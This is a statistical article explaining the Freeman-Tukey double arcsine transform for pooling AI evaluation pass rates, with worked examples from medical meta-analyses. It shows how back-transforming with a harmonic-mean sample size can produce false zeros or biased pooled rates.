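# Pooling AI evaluation pass rates with the double arcsine transform, and when converting back to a probability fails

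## How pass rates are pooled and what the double arcsine transform does

The Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transform converts a count of successes, such as 18 out of 20, into an angle. The angle's sampling variance (how much it would vary across repeated samples) depends almost entirely on the number of attempts rather than the underlying success rate. That makes angles from separate samples convenient to average. The transform is popular in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, where medical researchers use it to combine surveys of how common a disease is. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, traced two decades of growth in this use. Some reviews of machine learning use the transform too. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), for example, pools published accuracies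 with it because many of them lie near 1.0.

Evaluations of AI systems produce data of the same form. A model attempts n tasks and passes a of them, and a/n is its pass rate. Each execution of the evaluation is a separate run, even if only the random seed changes. People reporting results usually want to combine several pass rates into one estimate with an interval, which is called pooling. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, scores each of its 1,000 tasks over three independent runs and gives each model one overall score with a standard error. Many evaluations don't report an interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

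### Why raw pass rates pool badly near 0 and 1

If each of the n attempts in a run succeeds independently with the same probability p, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution and the pass rate has variance p(1−p)/n. Since p is unknown, evaluators usually substitute the observed pass rate. The square root of the result is the standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language model evaluations, suggests printing beneath every score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate.

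In a constructed example, an agent makes 20 attempts in each of three runs and passes 16, 18 and 20 of them, so its overall pass rate is 54 out of 60, or 0.90. The estimated variances of the three runs' pass rates are 0.008, 0.0045 and zero. The interval for the second run goes from 0.77 to 1.03, although a probability can't exceed 1. The interval for the third goes from 1 to 1, although 20 passes don't prove that the agent never fails.

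In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. An agent whose true pass rate is 0.95 will pass all 20 attempts in about 36% of runs, and each of those runs gives a zero-width interval at 1, which excludes the true rate. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, therefore cannot exceed about 64% for that agent, when it should be 95%. Coverage improves slowly with more data, and in simulations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues measured only 92.5% at 100 questions.

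Pooling makes the problem worse because the standard method, inverse-variance weighting, weights each run by one over its variance so that precise runs count for more. With raw pass rates, the three runs get weights of 125, 222 and infinity. The pooled rate is then 1 with a standard error of zero, based entirely on the perfect run, which is only a third of the data. Dropping the perfect run is hard to defend, and it doesn't fix the weighting. The run with 18 passes still gets almost twice the weight of the run with 16, although both had twenty attempts, and the pooled rate is 0.864 instead of 0.85. *Cardiovascular Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, a medical meta-analysis, gives this as a reason for transforming, because the variance shrinks near 0 or 1 and studies there get too much weight.

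The traditional remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds a/(n−a), which has a variance of approximately 1/a + 1/(n−a). A perfect run has odds of 20 to 0, so its logit is infinite unless analysts add a small constant, typically ½, to the counts. Adding ½ gives the perfect run a logit of 3.71 and a variance of 2.05. The three weights are then 3.2, 1.8 and 0.49, so the best run gets the least weight, and the pooled rate is 0.865, well below the overall 0.90. Adding 0.1 instead would give 0.852, and the data give no reason to prefer either constant.

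More generally, Lin and Xu note that pooling formulas treat each run's variance as a fixed, known number, but the variance of a logit depends on the count of successes, which is random. The estimate and its weight are therefore correlated, which biases the pooled result, especially when samples are small.

### From one arcsine to two

What one would like is a scale on which the variance does not involve p. The delta method, a standard result that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) sets out in its general form, gives a way to find it. If an estimate of p has variance V, then a smooth function g of that estimate has variance of approximately g′(p)² × V, where g′ is the derivative of g. For a pass rate, V is p(1−p)/n. So p drops out if g′(p) is proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), and the function with that derivative is the arcsine of the square root:

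$$g(p)=\arcsin\sqrt{p},\qquad g'(p)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{1}{4n}.$$

This is the single arcsine transform. It uses the arcsine because that function's derivative has the right shape; the angle has no meaning of its own here. The three runs of twenty become 1.107, 1.249 and 1.571 (angles in radians), each with variance 1/80, and the perfect run needs no correction. Converting back is also easy, because the inverse is the squared sine, which does not depend on the number of attempts.

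The delta method's variance is only approximate because the method replaces a curve with a straight line. Near 0 and 1 the arcsine curve is steep and bends sharply, so the line fits poorly when there are few attempts. For ten attempts at a true pass rate of 0.9, the exact binomial probabilities give the transformed value a variance of 0.041, about two thirds more than the delta method's 1/40. Most of the excess comes from the last step of the scale, because going from 10 passes to 9 lowers the angle by 0.32, while going from 9 to 8 lowers it by only 0.14.

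Statisticians have tried several ways of softening that step. Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, compares a family of them that add a constant c to the successes and 2c to the attempts before taking the arcsine. With c = 3/8, as Francis Anscombe showed in 1948, the variance is 1/(4n+2) with only a very small error. Freeman and Tukey took another route and combined two arcsines, one computed from a/(n+1) and the other from (a+1)/(n+1). Their average is the double arcsine transform:

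$$\theta=\frac{1}{2}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{a}{n+1}}+\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{a+1}{n+1}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{4n+2}.$$

With ten attempts, the double arcsine value rises by 0.12 from eight passes to nine and by 0.22 from nine to ten, so the steps are still uneven, but less so than with the single arcsine. At a true pass rate of 0.9, the exact variance of the transformed value is 0.0228 and the nominal variance is 1/42, or 0.0238. The discrepancy is 4%, compared with 66% for the single arcsine. Twenty passes in twenty attempts transform to 1.461, with a nominal variance of 1/82.

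This formula has two common scalings. The original, in Freeman and Tukey's *Transformations Related to the Angular and the Square Root* (1950), is the sum of the two arcsines without the ½, so its values are twice as large and its variance, 1/(n+0.5), is four times as large. Both scalings give the same final answer if the variance matches the formula, as metafor's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains (metafor is a widely used R package for meta-analysis, and it keeps the ½). Taking the angle from one scaling and the variance from the other makes the interval twice or half as wide as it should be. All the angles below include the ½.

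Freeman and Tukey found that the variance is within 6% of its nominal value in almost all cases where np, the expected number of successes, is at least 1. The transform treats successes and failures symmetrically, so for a strong model the expected number of failures should be at least 1. With 20 attempts, that means a true pass rate of at most 0.95. At 0.99, the exact variance is only about a third of the nominal 1/82. Using the nominal value then overstates the uncertainty, which is arguably safer than understating it, but the variance no longer stays nearly constant across pass rates, as the method assumes.

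Freeman and Tukey's 1950 paper studies approximations for testing a hypothesis about x successes in a single sample of n, or for setting confidence limits on it, and offers the averaged arcsine to stabilise the variance. Others later extended the transform to meta-analysis. Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, accept that it stabilises the variance of a single proportion better than the plain arcsine does. They object to using it for pooling because it puts runs of unequal size on different scales.

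Brown's reservation is about bias. He preferred c = ¼ because it keeps the average transformed value close to arcsin √p, so that squaring the sine gives back p. The double arcsine behaves much like c = ½, which pulls the average toward the middle of the scale, and more strongly when n is small. For a single run this is harmless, because an inverse that accounts for n can undo the shift.

### Weights, and what the runs have in common

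Once every run has a transformed value θᵢ and a variance vᵢ = 1/(4nᵢ+2), the pooled value is a weighted mean:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum w_i\theta_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{v_i}=4n_i+2,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}.$$

The weights now depend only on the numbers of attempts. Three runs of twenty get 82 each, whatever their results.

These weights belong to the common-effect model, also called the fixed-effect model. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* defines it as a model in which every study estimates the same quantity and the observed results differ only through sampling. For an AI evaluation, this means that all the runs share one true pass rate. That assumption is fair when the same AI model is run on equivalent tasks with a new random seed, but much less plausible when the runs used different prompts, tool settings or sets of tasks.

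In the random-effects model, each run has its own true value. These values follow a normal distribution around an overall mean, and the analyst estimates the variance of that distribution, τ², from the data. The observed value for run i has variance vᵢ + τ², and its weight is one over that sum. *Estimation in meta‐analyses of mean difference and standardized mean difference* gives this as the standard form and cautions that the usual standard error, which treats the estimated weights as exact, may be unsatisfactory.

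The choice between a common-effect and a random-effects model can matter a great deal when runs differ in size. For a run of 1,000 attempts and a run of 10, the common-effect weights are 4,002 and 42, a ratio of 95 to 1. Under a random-effects model with τ² = 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 in true pass rates near one half, the weights are about 98 and 30. The small run now gets nearly a quarter of the total weight, because 1,000 attempts give a precise estimate of one run's true rate but little information about how other runs would differ from it.

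The arcsine scale is not ideal for this second model because, as Lin and Xu point out, a normal distribution is unbounded, whereas arcsine values have a minimum and a maximum. If the average pass rate is close to 1, some of the model's true values exceed that maximum and so correspond to no possible pass rate.

### Converting back to a probability

The pooled value is still an angle, and nobody wants to read in an evaluation report that an agent scored 1.26 radians. Turning it into a probability is the back-transformation. For the single arcsine this is sine squared and there is nothing to decide. For the double arcsine, J. J. Miller published the inverse in 1978. Jeong (2018), in *Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation*, writes it as

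$$p=\frac{1}{2}\left[1-\mathrm{sgn}(\cos 2\theta)\sqrt{1-\left(\sin 2\theta+\frac{\sin 2\theta-1/\sin 2\theta}{N}\right)^{2}}\,\right],$$

where sgn is +1 or −1 according to the sign of what follows it. For the doubled scaling one reads the angle itself in place of 2θ, and *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) prints the formula in that form.

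N appears once, as the divisor of the last term. Why it has to be there is easiest to see from the two arcsines that make up θ. Call them α and β, the second being the larger. Their squared sines are a/(N+1) and (a+1)/(N+1), which differ by 1/(N+1). A trigonometric identity makes the same difference equal to sin(β+α) × sin(β−α). Since β+α is 2θ, it follows that

$$\sin(\beta-\alpha)=\frac{1}{(N+1)\sin 2\theta}.$$

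The average of the two angles determines their sum, but recovering the count also requires the difference between them, which depends on N. As N grows, the difference and the term containing N both approach zero, and the formula for converting back to a probability reduces to the squared sine of the average angle.

Viechtbauer (2017), the developer of metafor, gives a small example in a mailing list reply titled *Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation and harmonic mean*. Four successes in ten give a transformed value of θ = 0.6936. Miller's formula with N = 10 converts this back to exactly 0.4, while sine squared gives 0.4087. For a single run, the correct N is known, so Miller's inverse is exact.

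When several runs have the same size, the choice of N is just as clear. The three runs of twenty have double arcsine values of 1.090, 1.220 and 1.461, with a mean of 1.257. With N = 20, this converts to 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.98. The result is sensible, with no infinite weights, no constant to pick and no limit above 1. It is higher than the overall rate of 0.90 because the arcsine scale is stretched near its ends, which puts the perfect run further from the others and raises the mean. A larger N would lower the result, as far as 0.905 with sine squared. That isn't a reason to use a larger N here, since sine squared would also convert three runs of 18 out of 20, each with a pass rate of 0.90, to 0.88.

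When the runs differ in size, the pooled angle did not come from a sample of any particular size, and the analyst has to supply a number. This is the plug-in sample size. Miller proposed the harmonic mean of the runs' sample sizes, which is the number of runs k divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$N=\frac{k}{1/n_1+1/n_2+\dots+1/n_k}.$$

The harmonic mean gives the most weight to the smallest runs. For two runs of 10 and 1,000 attempts, it is just under 20, while the ordinary mean is 505. Röver and Friede remark that Miller gave no rationale for choosing it, and Viechtbauer calls it "a rather heuristic method" that may or may not work well.

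Only a limited range of angles can be converted back to a probability. For a given N, the transform produces angles from ½ arcsin √(1/(N+1)), when there are no successes, to π/2 − ½ arcsin √(1/(N+1)), when there are no failures. Miller's formula still returns numbers for angles outside this range, but they are meaningless, and Jeong's remedy is to set p to 0 below the range and to 1 above it. A pooled angle can fall outside the range for the chosen N even when every run's angle was inside the range for its own n. This is how Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019) got a pooled rate of exactly zero in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation*.

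### Miller's four samples

Miller illustrated the method with four small samples: 3 successes out of 11, 6 out of 17, 10 out of 21 and 1 out of 6. *Miller (1978)*, a worked example in the metafor package's documentation, reproduces the calculation.

For the first sample, the two fractions are 3/12 and 4/12, whose square roots are 0.5 and 0.577. The arcsines of those square roots are 0.5236 and 0.6155, and their average is 0.5695. The variance is 1/(4 × 11 + 2), or 1/46, so the weight is 46. The same calculation applies to the other three samples.

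| Successes / attempts | Pass rate | Transformed value | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 11 | 0.273 | 0.5695 | 0.0217 | 46 |
| 6 / 17 | 0.353 | 0.6444 | 0.0143 | 70 |
| 10 / 21 | 0.476 | 0.7626 | 0.0116 | 86 |
| 1 / 6 | 0.167 | 0.4758 | 0.0385 | 26 |

The weights sum to 228 and the weighted values sum to 149.265 before rounding, so the pooled value is 149.265/228, or 0.6547. Its standard error is 1/√228, or 0.0662, so the 95% interval on the transformed scale runs from 0.5249 to 0.7845.

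A common-effect model looks reasonable here. The usual test for differences between samples adds up each sample's weighted squared distance from the pooled value. The total is 2.18, compared with an average of about 3 from chance alone (p = 0.54). Because the total is below that average, the simplest estimate of τ² is zero, and a random-effects analysis using that estimate would give the same answer.

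The last step is to convert the pooled angle back to a probability. N is the harmonic mean of the sample sizes 11, 17, 21 and 6. Their reciprocals sum to 0.364, so N is 4/0.364, or 10.99. Twice the pooled angle is 1.3094, which has a sine of 0.9660 and a positive cosine. The term containing N is (0.9660 − 1.0352)/10.99, or −0.0063, and adding it to the sine gives 0.9597 for the inner bracket. One minus the square of 0.9597 is 0.0789, and the square root of that is 0.281. Because the cosine is positive, the square root is subtracted from 1, and half of 1 − 0.281 is 0.36. The same steps convert the limits of the interval to 0.23 and 0.50.

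The raw counts add up to 20 out of 55, or 0.364, so the pooled 0.36 is as expected. The weights matter more than the transform in this example. Miller also computed an unweighted mean, in which the sample of six counts as much as the sample of twenty-one, and this mean converts to 0.32 (0.18 to 0.47).

The documentation page ends by advising strongly against the transform for pooling proportions, although nothing in these four samples suggests a problem. The pooled angle and both of its limits lie well inside the permitted range, which for N = 10.99 runs from about 0.15 to 1.42. The choice of N also makes little difference. The estimate is 0.351 with N = 6, the smallest sample size, 0.365 with N = 21, the largest, and 0.371 with sine squared, which treats N as infinite. These differences are small compared with the interval around the estimate, which is 0.27 wide.

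## Five hepatitis surveys whose pooled rate came out as zero

The choice of N hardly mattered for Miller's four samples, which had between 6 and 21 members, but it decided the result in the data that Schwarzer and colleagues analysed. They used an unpublished dataset of 28 surveys of hepatitis C in the general population of Nepal, in which 3,696 of 972,123 people had antibodies to the virus. Their article pools only five of the surveys to keep the example simple. Each of the five found at least one infected person, but the double arcsine transform with the harmonic-mean convention gave a pooled rate of exactly zero, with an interval of zero width. Schwarzer and colleagues saw similar problems in the full dataset.

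| Method | Infections per 1,000, common-effect model (95% interval) | Infections per 1,000, random-effects model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single arcsine | 1.94 (1.77 to 2.13) | 1.94 (1.76 to 2.13) |
| Double arcsine, N = 85 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Logit | 1.96 (1.79 to 2.15) | 4.27 (1.29 to 14.01) |
| Logistic regression on the counts | 1.95 (1.78 to 2.14) | 1.95 (1.78 to 2.14) |

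The logit also gave a poor result under the random-effects model, for a different reason. The two smallest surveys found one infection each, and a normal approximation is poor for a single case. For one infection among 29 people, the approximate interval on the logit scale converts to 4.8 to 208 per 1,000, while the exact interval is 0.9 to 178. Only the exact interval includes the rate of 1.95 per 1,000 suggested by the large surveys. The logit analysis therefore treats the small surveys as truly different, which inflates the estimated spread between surveys and raises the average. The binomial mixed model, which Schwarzer and colleagues recommend, avoids this by using the counts directly.

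The estimate of 4.27 is poor, but its wide interval includes 1.95. The double arcsine result excludes every survey's observed rate.

### Where the 85 came from

Schwarzer and colleagues report that the smallest survey had 29 people, and Röver and Friede give the counts for two of the others. The harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of the five sample sizes then imply that the remaining two surveys had 44 and about 217,150 people. The pooled logistic regression implies about 422 infections in the largest survey. The last two columns below compare each survey's contribution to the pooled angle under the common-effect model with its contribution to the sum of reciprocals that determines the harmonic mean.

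| Infected / tested | Rate per 1,000 | Share of pooling weight | Share of sum of reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 29 | 34.5 | 0.01% | 58.7% |
| 1 / 44 | 22.7 | 0.02% | 38.7% |
| 1 / 676 | 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 32 / 16,557 | 1.9 | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| about 422 / 217,150 | 1.9 | 92.6% | 0.01% |

The pooled angle depends almost entirely on the largest survey, while the harmonic mean N is determined almost entirely by the two smallest, which together contain 73 of the roughly 234,000 people. Removing those two surveys changes the pooled angle only from 0.0442 to 0.0441, but it raises N from 85 to about 1,940 and the pooled rate from zero to 1.70 per 1,000.

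The mismatch will recur whenever one run in a collection is small. The harmonic mean N of k sample sizes is always less than k times the smallest, so if the smallest of five surveys has 29 people, N is below 145 however large the other four are.

### The floor

A small N causes trouble because it raises the transform's minimum, ½ arcsin √(1/(N+1)), which is the angle for a sample with no successes (here, no infections). With N = 85, the minimum is 0.054. The pooled value for Nepal is 0.044, with an interval from 0.042 to 0.046, so the estimate and both its limits are below the minimum and can't be converted to a rate.

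The pooled value of 0.044 is a sensible summary of the angles. The largest survey has almost the same transformed value, which can be that low because the survey's floor is only about 0.001. The error comes from converting the angle back to a probability as though it came from a sample of 85.

One can work out in advance when this will happen. Let q be the rate that sine squared would give for the pooled angle, here 1.95 per 1,000. Because sin² 2θ equals 4q(1−q), the pooled angle is at or below the floor whenever

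$$4q(1-q)(N+1)\le 1.$$

For rare events, the estimate converts back to zero when Nq is below roughly one quarter, meaning that a sample of size N would contain less than a quarter of a case on average. At the Nepal rate, a sample of N = 85 would contain an average of 0.17 of a case. The estimate rises above zero only when N exceeds about 127, which agrees with the "around 120" that Schwarzer and colleagues read from their graph.

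### Clipping and folding

The result for an angle below the floor depends on the software. Schwarzer and colleagues used meta, a package Schwarzer wrote for the statistical language R. Its conversion function, published in the package's *Auxiliary functions for (back) transformations*, computes the floor and ceiling for the chosen N. It returns 0 for any angle below the floor and 1 for any angle above the ceiling, without a warning, and applies Miller's formula only in between. Since the whole Nepal interval was below the floor, all three numbers became zero.

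The clipping follows Jeong's remedy for what he calls the "erratic behavior" of the unclipped formula. Miller's formula squares the term sin 2θ + (sin 2θ − 1/sin 2θ)/N, which is zero at the floor and negative below it. Squaring removes the sign, so the converted rate rises again as the angle falls below the floor.

For Nepal, the sine of twice the pooled angle is 0.0883 and the term containing N is −0.1322, so the bracket is −0.0440. Its square is 0.0019, and the formula gives a rate of about 0.0005, or half an infection per 1,000. The limits of the interval are reversed, with the lower one at 0.74 per 1,000 and the upper one at 0.29. The error is larger at smaller angles. With N still at 85, an angle of 0.030 converts to 4.6 per 1,000 and an angle of 0.020 to 16 per 1,000, although sine squared gives 0.9 and 0.4. The reported rate keeps rising as the infection gets rarer, until it reaches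 one half at an angle of about 0.006. Below that angle, the formula requires the square root of a negative number.

Barendregt and colleagues had described instability only near 0, but Jeong's graphs show the same fold near 1. For N = 85, the largest angle the transform can produce is 1.517. If an analyst counted the uninfected people in Nepal instead of the infected ones, the pooled angle would be 1.527, which is above that maximum. Converting it back would give exactly 1 with clipping or 0.9995 without it, while the other methods imply 0.998.

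Clipping is probably less harmful. A pooled rate of exactly zero with a zero-width interval should make readers suspicious, because it can't be right if even one survey found a case. They have little reason to doubt a rate of half an infection per 1,000, which looks like an ordinary estimate.

A pooled rate of zero doesn't always arouse suspicion, though. In *Misleading Meta-Analyses during COVID-19 Pandemic*, Llanaj and Muka (2022) criticised a review of how often people without symptoms pass on the virus, partly because the reviewers had added ½ to counts of zero. They reanalysed the data with the double arcsine transform. Four studies had found 0 infections among 91 contacts, 1 among 305, 1 among 119 and 0 among 4. The pooled rate was 0%, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, and they reported it as 0% asymptomatic transmission even though two of the contacts had been infected.

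These counts produce the same failure as the Nepal surveys. The harmonic mean of the sample sizes is 14.7, which puts the floor at 0.128, above both the pooled angle (0.077) and its upper limit (0.120). The study of four contacts is responsible. Although it found no infections, leaving it out raises the pooled rate from zero to 0.26%. Llanaj and Muka then added a fifth study, with 3 infections among 106 contacts, and still got 0.0%, with an upper limit of 0.3%. The five studies together had 5 infections among 625 contacts, or 0.8%, well above that limit. The largest study here had only 305 contacts, so a false zero can occur without a survey of 200,000 people.

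### A harmful behaviour reported as never occurring

In a safety evaluation, an infection corresponds to a rare harmful action, such as an agent deleting files without permission. The sample sizes are often just as uneven. Evaluators might have one set of 20 scenarios that experts built by hand and four automated sets with thousands of attempts each.

With five sets and a smallest size of 20, the harmonic mean N is below 100, so by the condition above, any pooled rate under about 2.5 per 1,000 becomes exactly zero. The agent could delete files in all five sets, dozens of times in total, and the reported rate would be 0.00. Running more automated attempts doesn't help, because N stays below 100 while the interval around the pooled angle gets narrower. Once the upper limit is also below the floor, the reported interval has zero width, and the false zero looks more certain than it did with less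 data. If the evaluators instead pool the share of attempts without a deletion, the same arithmetic gives a rate of 100%.

This error is especially serious in a safety report because readers will take a rate of zero to mean that the behaviour never occurred. Evaluators can easily check for it by adding up the raw event counts. If the total is above zero but the pooled rate is zero, the conversion has failed.

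### Trying other values of N

Schwarzer and colleagues call 85 "obviously the wrong choice" for these surveys and recalculated the pooled rate with other sample sizes.

| N | Common-effect rate per 1,000 | Random-effects rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 (harmonic mean) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 500 | 1.083 | 1.097 |
| 1,000 | 1.486 | 1.500 |
| 1,254 (geometric mean) | 1.575 | 1.590 |
| 10,000 | 1.902 | 1.917 |
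| 46,892 (arithmetic mean) | 1.941 | 1.956 |
| 100,000 | 1.947 | 1.962 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.951 | 1.966 |

Getting above the floor is clearly not enough. At N = 500 the rate is positive and looks reasonable, but it is 45% below what the other common-effect methods give. For rare events, Miller's formula is close to

$$p\approx q\left(1-\frac{1}{4Nq}\right)^{2},$$

so what matters is Nq, the expected number of cases in a sample of N. The result comes within 5% of q only when Nq reaches about 10, which for Nepal means an N of roughly 5,000.

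Jeong offers a different guide, the maximum percent error, to when N is large enough to ignore. It compares the double arcsine with the single arcsine at a rate of 1, where the error is 5% at N = 40 and 1.4% at N = 500. It is a poor guide for rare events. At a rate of 1 the angle is about 1.57, so a small absolute difference is a small percentage of it. Near 0 the same difference can be larger than the angle, and at exactly 0 Jeong's ratio divides by zero. For the Nepal surveys, his 1.4% at N = 500 corresponds to the gap between 1.08 and 1.95 infections per 1,000.

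Schwarzer and colleagues consider it mandatory to repeat the conversion with other sample sizes whenever someone uses this transform. The current manual of the R package meta includes the same advice, with other transformations as an alternative check. The package still uses the harmonic mean. Schwarzer (2024) confirmed this in *Output value reported from metaprop function*, replying to a user who had tried to reproduce a result with a different N. R package meta's *The Voorhees Release* (2026) still refers to the harmonic mean in its notes on the conversion.

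This check can reveal the problem only if it covers a wide range of sample sizes. An analyst who tried 50, 85 and 110 for Nepal would get zero each time and might conclude that the result was robust. The range should extend at least to the size of the largest run.

Schwarzer and colleagues admit that an analyst can't tell which value to report even from a wide range. Under the random-effects model, the arithmetic mean gives 1.96 infections per 1,000 and the geometric mean gives 1.59, and they find it "rather unclear" which of the two to rely on. The difference matters because 1.59 lies outside the single arcsine's interval of 1.76 to 2.13. Doi and Xu (2021) still defend the double arcsine transform in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions*, calling recent criticisms of it "seriously misleading". Röver and Friede cite them for the suggestion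 that a better inverse or a more suitable N would solve the problem.

For Nepal, the arithmetic mean looks like the right N, since its result agrees with the single arcsine and the logistic regression. It works because one enormous survey supplies nearly all the weight, so a very large N suits the pooled angle. A random-effects model with a large spread between surveys would weight them more evenly, and the small surveys, whose angles are on a different scale, would count for much more. An analyst who needs the single arcsine or a regression to choose N already has an estimate that doesn't depend on N.

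## Equal success rates that do not pool to the same rate

Röver and Friede attribute the Nepal result to the forward step, where each count becomes an angle, so they don't think a better N in the conversion back would fix it. The double arcsine formula contains the number of attempts, which puts runs of different sizes on different scales before anyone averages them. They think an inverse that seems to avoid the problem may only be hiding it.

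### A separate curve for each number of attempts

For a fixed n, each extra pass raises the transform's angle, so a plot of angle against pass rate is a single rising curve.

A different n gives a different curve. All of them cross at a pass rate of one half, where the angle is π/4 whatever the number of attempts. Everywhere else, a smaller n puts the angle closer to the middle of the scale. Expanding the two arcsines around p gives the approximate size of this pull:

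$$\theta_n(p)\approx\arcsin\sqrt p+\frac{1-2p}{4(n+1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For example, one pass in ten attempts has an angle of 0.373, and squaring its sine would give 13.3%. For 1,000 passes in 10,000 attempts, the angle is 0.322 and the result would be 10.0%.

When n is fixed, the angle rises with the number of passes. When the pass rate is fixed, the angle falls as n grows if the rate is below one half, and rises if the rate is above it. If two runs differ in both pass rate and n, the run with the higher pass rate can therefore have the lower angle.

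### Reversed order

Röver and Friede found such a pair among the Nepal surveys. One survey had 32 infections among 16,557 people, which gives a rate of 0.00193 and an angle of 0.0443. Another had 1 infection among 676 people, which gives a lower rate, 0.00148, but a larger angle, 0.0464. At the larger survey's sample size, an angle of 0.0464 corresponds to a rate of about 0.00212, over 40% higher than the smaller survey's observed rate. Pooling the two can give a rate higher than either survey's.

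Short evaluation runs can produce a bigger reversal. Suppose an agent passes 3 out of 3 attempts in one run and 24 out of 25 in another. For the perfect run, the fractions in the formula are 3/4 and 4/4. The arcsines of their square roots are 1.047 and 1.571, so the angle is 1.309. For the longer run, the fractions are 24/26 and 25/26, the arcsines are 1.290 and 1.373, and the angle is 1.332. The perfect run therefore ranks below the run with a failure, even though 1.309 is the highest angle that three attempts can produce. On the curve for 25 attempts, that angle corresponds to a pass rate of 94.9%.

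Three passes are weak evidence of a high pass rate, which is a reason for this order, but the weights already account for that, with 14 for the short run and 102 for the long one. The transform also lowers the short run's value, and adding more short runs doesn't remove that effect. An agent that passed every attempt in forty runs of three would have 120 passes and no failures, but its average angle would still be 1.309, below that of the single run with 24 passes out of 25.

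The single arcsine can't reverse the order of two runs, because it uses only the pass rate. It gives 1.571 for the perfect run and 1.369 for the other.

### One model, four evaluation sets

A reversal can occur only between two different pass rates. In another example, Röver and Friede use four samples with the same rate: 1/10, 10/100, 100/1,000 and 1,000/10,000. These could be one model's results on four sets of hard problems, from ten that experts wrote to 10,000 that a program generated. The model solves 10% of each set, so any sensible method should return a pooled rate of 10%.

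| Passes / attempts | Angle | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 10 | 0.3734 | 42 | 0.1% |
| 10 / 100 | 0.3282 | 402 | 0.9% |
| 100 / 1,000 | 0.3224 | 4,002 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 / 10,000 | 0.3218 | 40,002 | 90.0% |

Under the common-effect model, the pooled angle is 0.3220 with a standard error of 0.0047, so the 95% interval runs from 0.3127 to 0.3313. The reciprocals of the four sample sizes sum to 0.1111, so their harmonic mean is 4/0.1111, or 36.

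In Miller's formula, the sine of twice the pooled angle is 0.6004 and the term containing N is (0.6004 − 1.6657)/36, or −0.0296. Their sum, the inner bracket, is 0.5708, and the formula returns 8.9%. The limits of the interval convert to 8.4% and 9.5%, so the interval excludes 10% even though the model scored 10% on every set.

The same thing happens at high pass rates, because the transform treats passes and failures alike. A model that passed exactly 90% of each set would get a pooled rate of 91.1%, with an interval from 90.5% to 91.6%. Neither result looks wrong. An analyst could get both without making an unusual choice, because the R package meta converts with the harmonic mean.

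The pooled angle is nearly right, exceeding the single arcsine's value for 10% by 0.0002, about a twentieth of a standard error. The error arises because the formula converts this angle to a pass rate using the curve for 36 attempts, where a pass rate of 10% has an angle of 0.339. The ten handwritten problems cause most of the error. Without them, N is 270 and the pooled rate is 9.9%, with an interval from 9.3% to 10.4%.

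### Which N would have worked

The four sets also make it possible to work out which N would have been suitable. Away from 0 and 1, the pull toward the middle is roughly c/n, where c depends only on the pass rate. The common-effect weights are roughly proportional to n. If all k runs have the same pass rate, the average pull on the pooled angle is therefore

$$\frac{\sum n_i\,(c/n_i)}{\sum n_i}=\frac{kc}{\sum n_i}=\frac{c}{\bar n},$$

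where n̄ is the ordinary arithmetic mean of the sample sizes. That is the pull on a single run of n̄ attempts. Here the arithmetic mean is about 2,778, and using it as N does return 10.0%.

If every run counts equally, the average pull is instead c times the mean of 1/nᵢ, which is c divided by the harmonic mean of the nᵢ. Miller's choice of N therefore suits an unweighted mean of the angles, one of the two means he computed. He didn't give a reason for his choice, and this may have been it, but it doesn't apply to weights that favour large runs.

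This result partly supports keeping the transform and looking for a better N, but the suitable N depends on the pass rate the analyst is estimating. For a run of 10 and a run of 1,000, both with a pass rate of 10%, the N that returns 10% is about 555. If both runs have a pass rate of 100%, the N whose highest angle matches the pooled angle is about 840. Under a random-effects model, the suitable N also depends on τ², which changes the weights.

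Using a very large N isn't safe either. Suppose an agent makes 100 short runs of ten attempts, passing once in each, and one long run of 1,000 attempts, passing 100 times. Every run has a pass rate of 10%. The short runs together get about half the weight, and the pooled angle is 0.3485. Converting back with the harmonic mean of the run sizes, 10.1, gives a pass rate of 8.3% (6.9% to 9.8%). Sine squared, which is the limit for very large N, gives 11.7% (10.3% to 13.1%). The first interval is entirely below 10% and the second is entirely above it.

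### Differences between runs that are only differences in size

Choosing the right N for the conversion can't correct anything the analyst calculated before it, including the estimated spread between runs. This supports Röver and Friede's diagnosis more strongly than the four 10% samples do, because a different N corrects the pooled result for those samples.

For the Nepal surveys, Schwarzer and colleagues estimate a standard deviation between surveys of 0.0020 radians with the double arcsine and 0.0003 radians with the single arcsine. The two smallest surveys account for most of the gap. Their rates were already far above the others, and the double arcsine raises their angles further. Together they add 7.1 under the double arcsine and 4.4 under the single arcsine to the sum of weighted squared distances used to test for differences between surveys. Chance alone would give a total of about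 4 for all five surveys.

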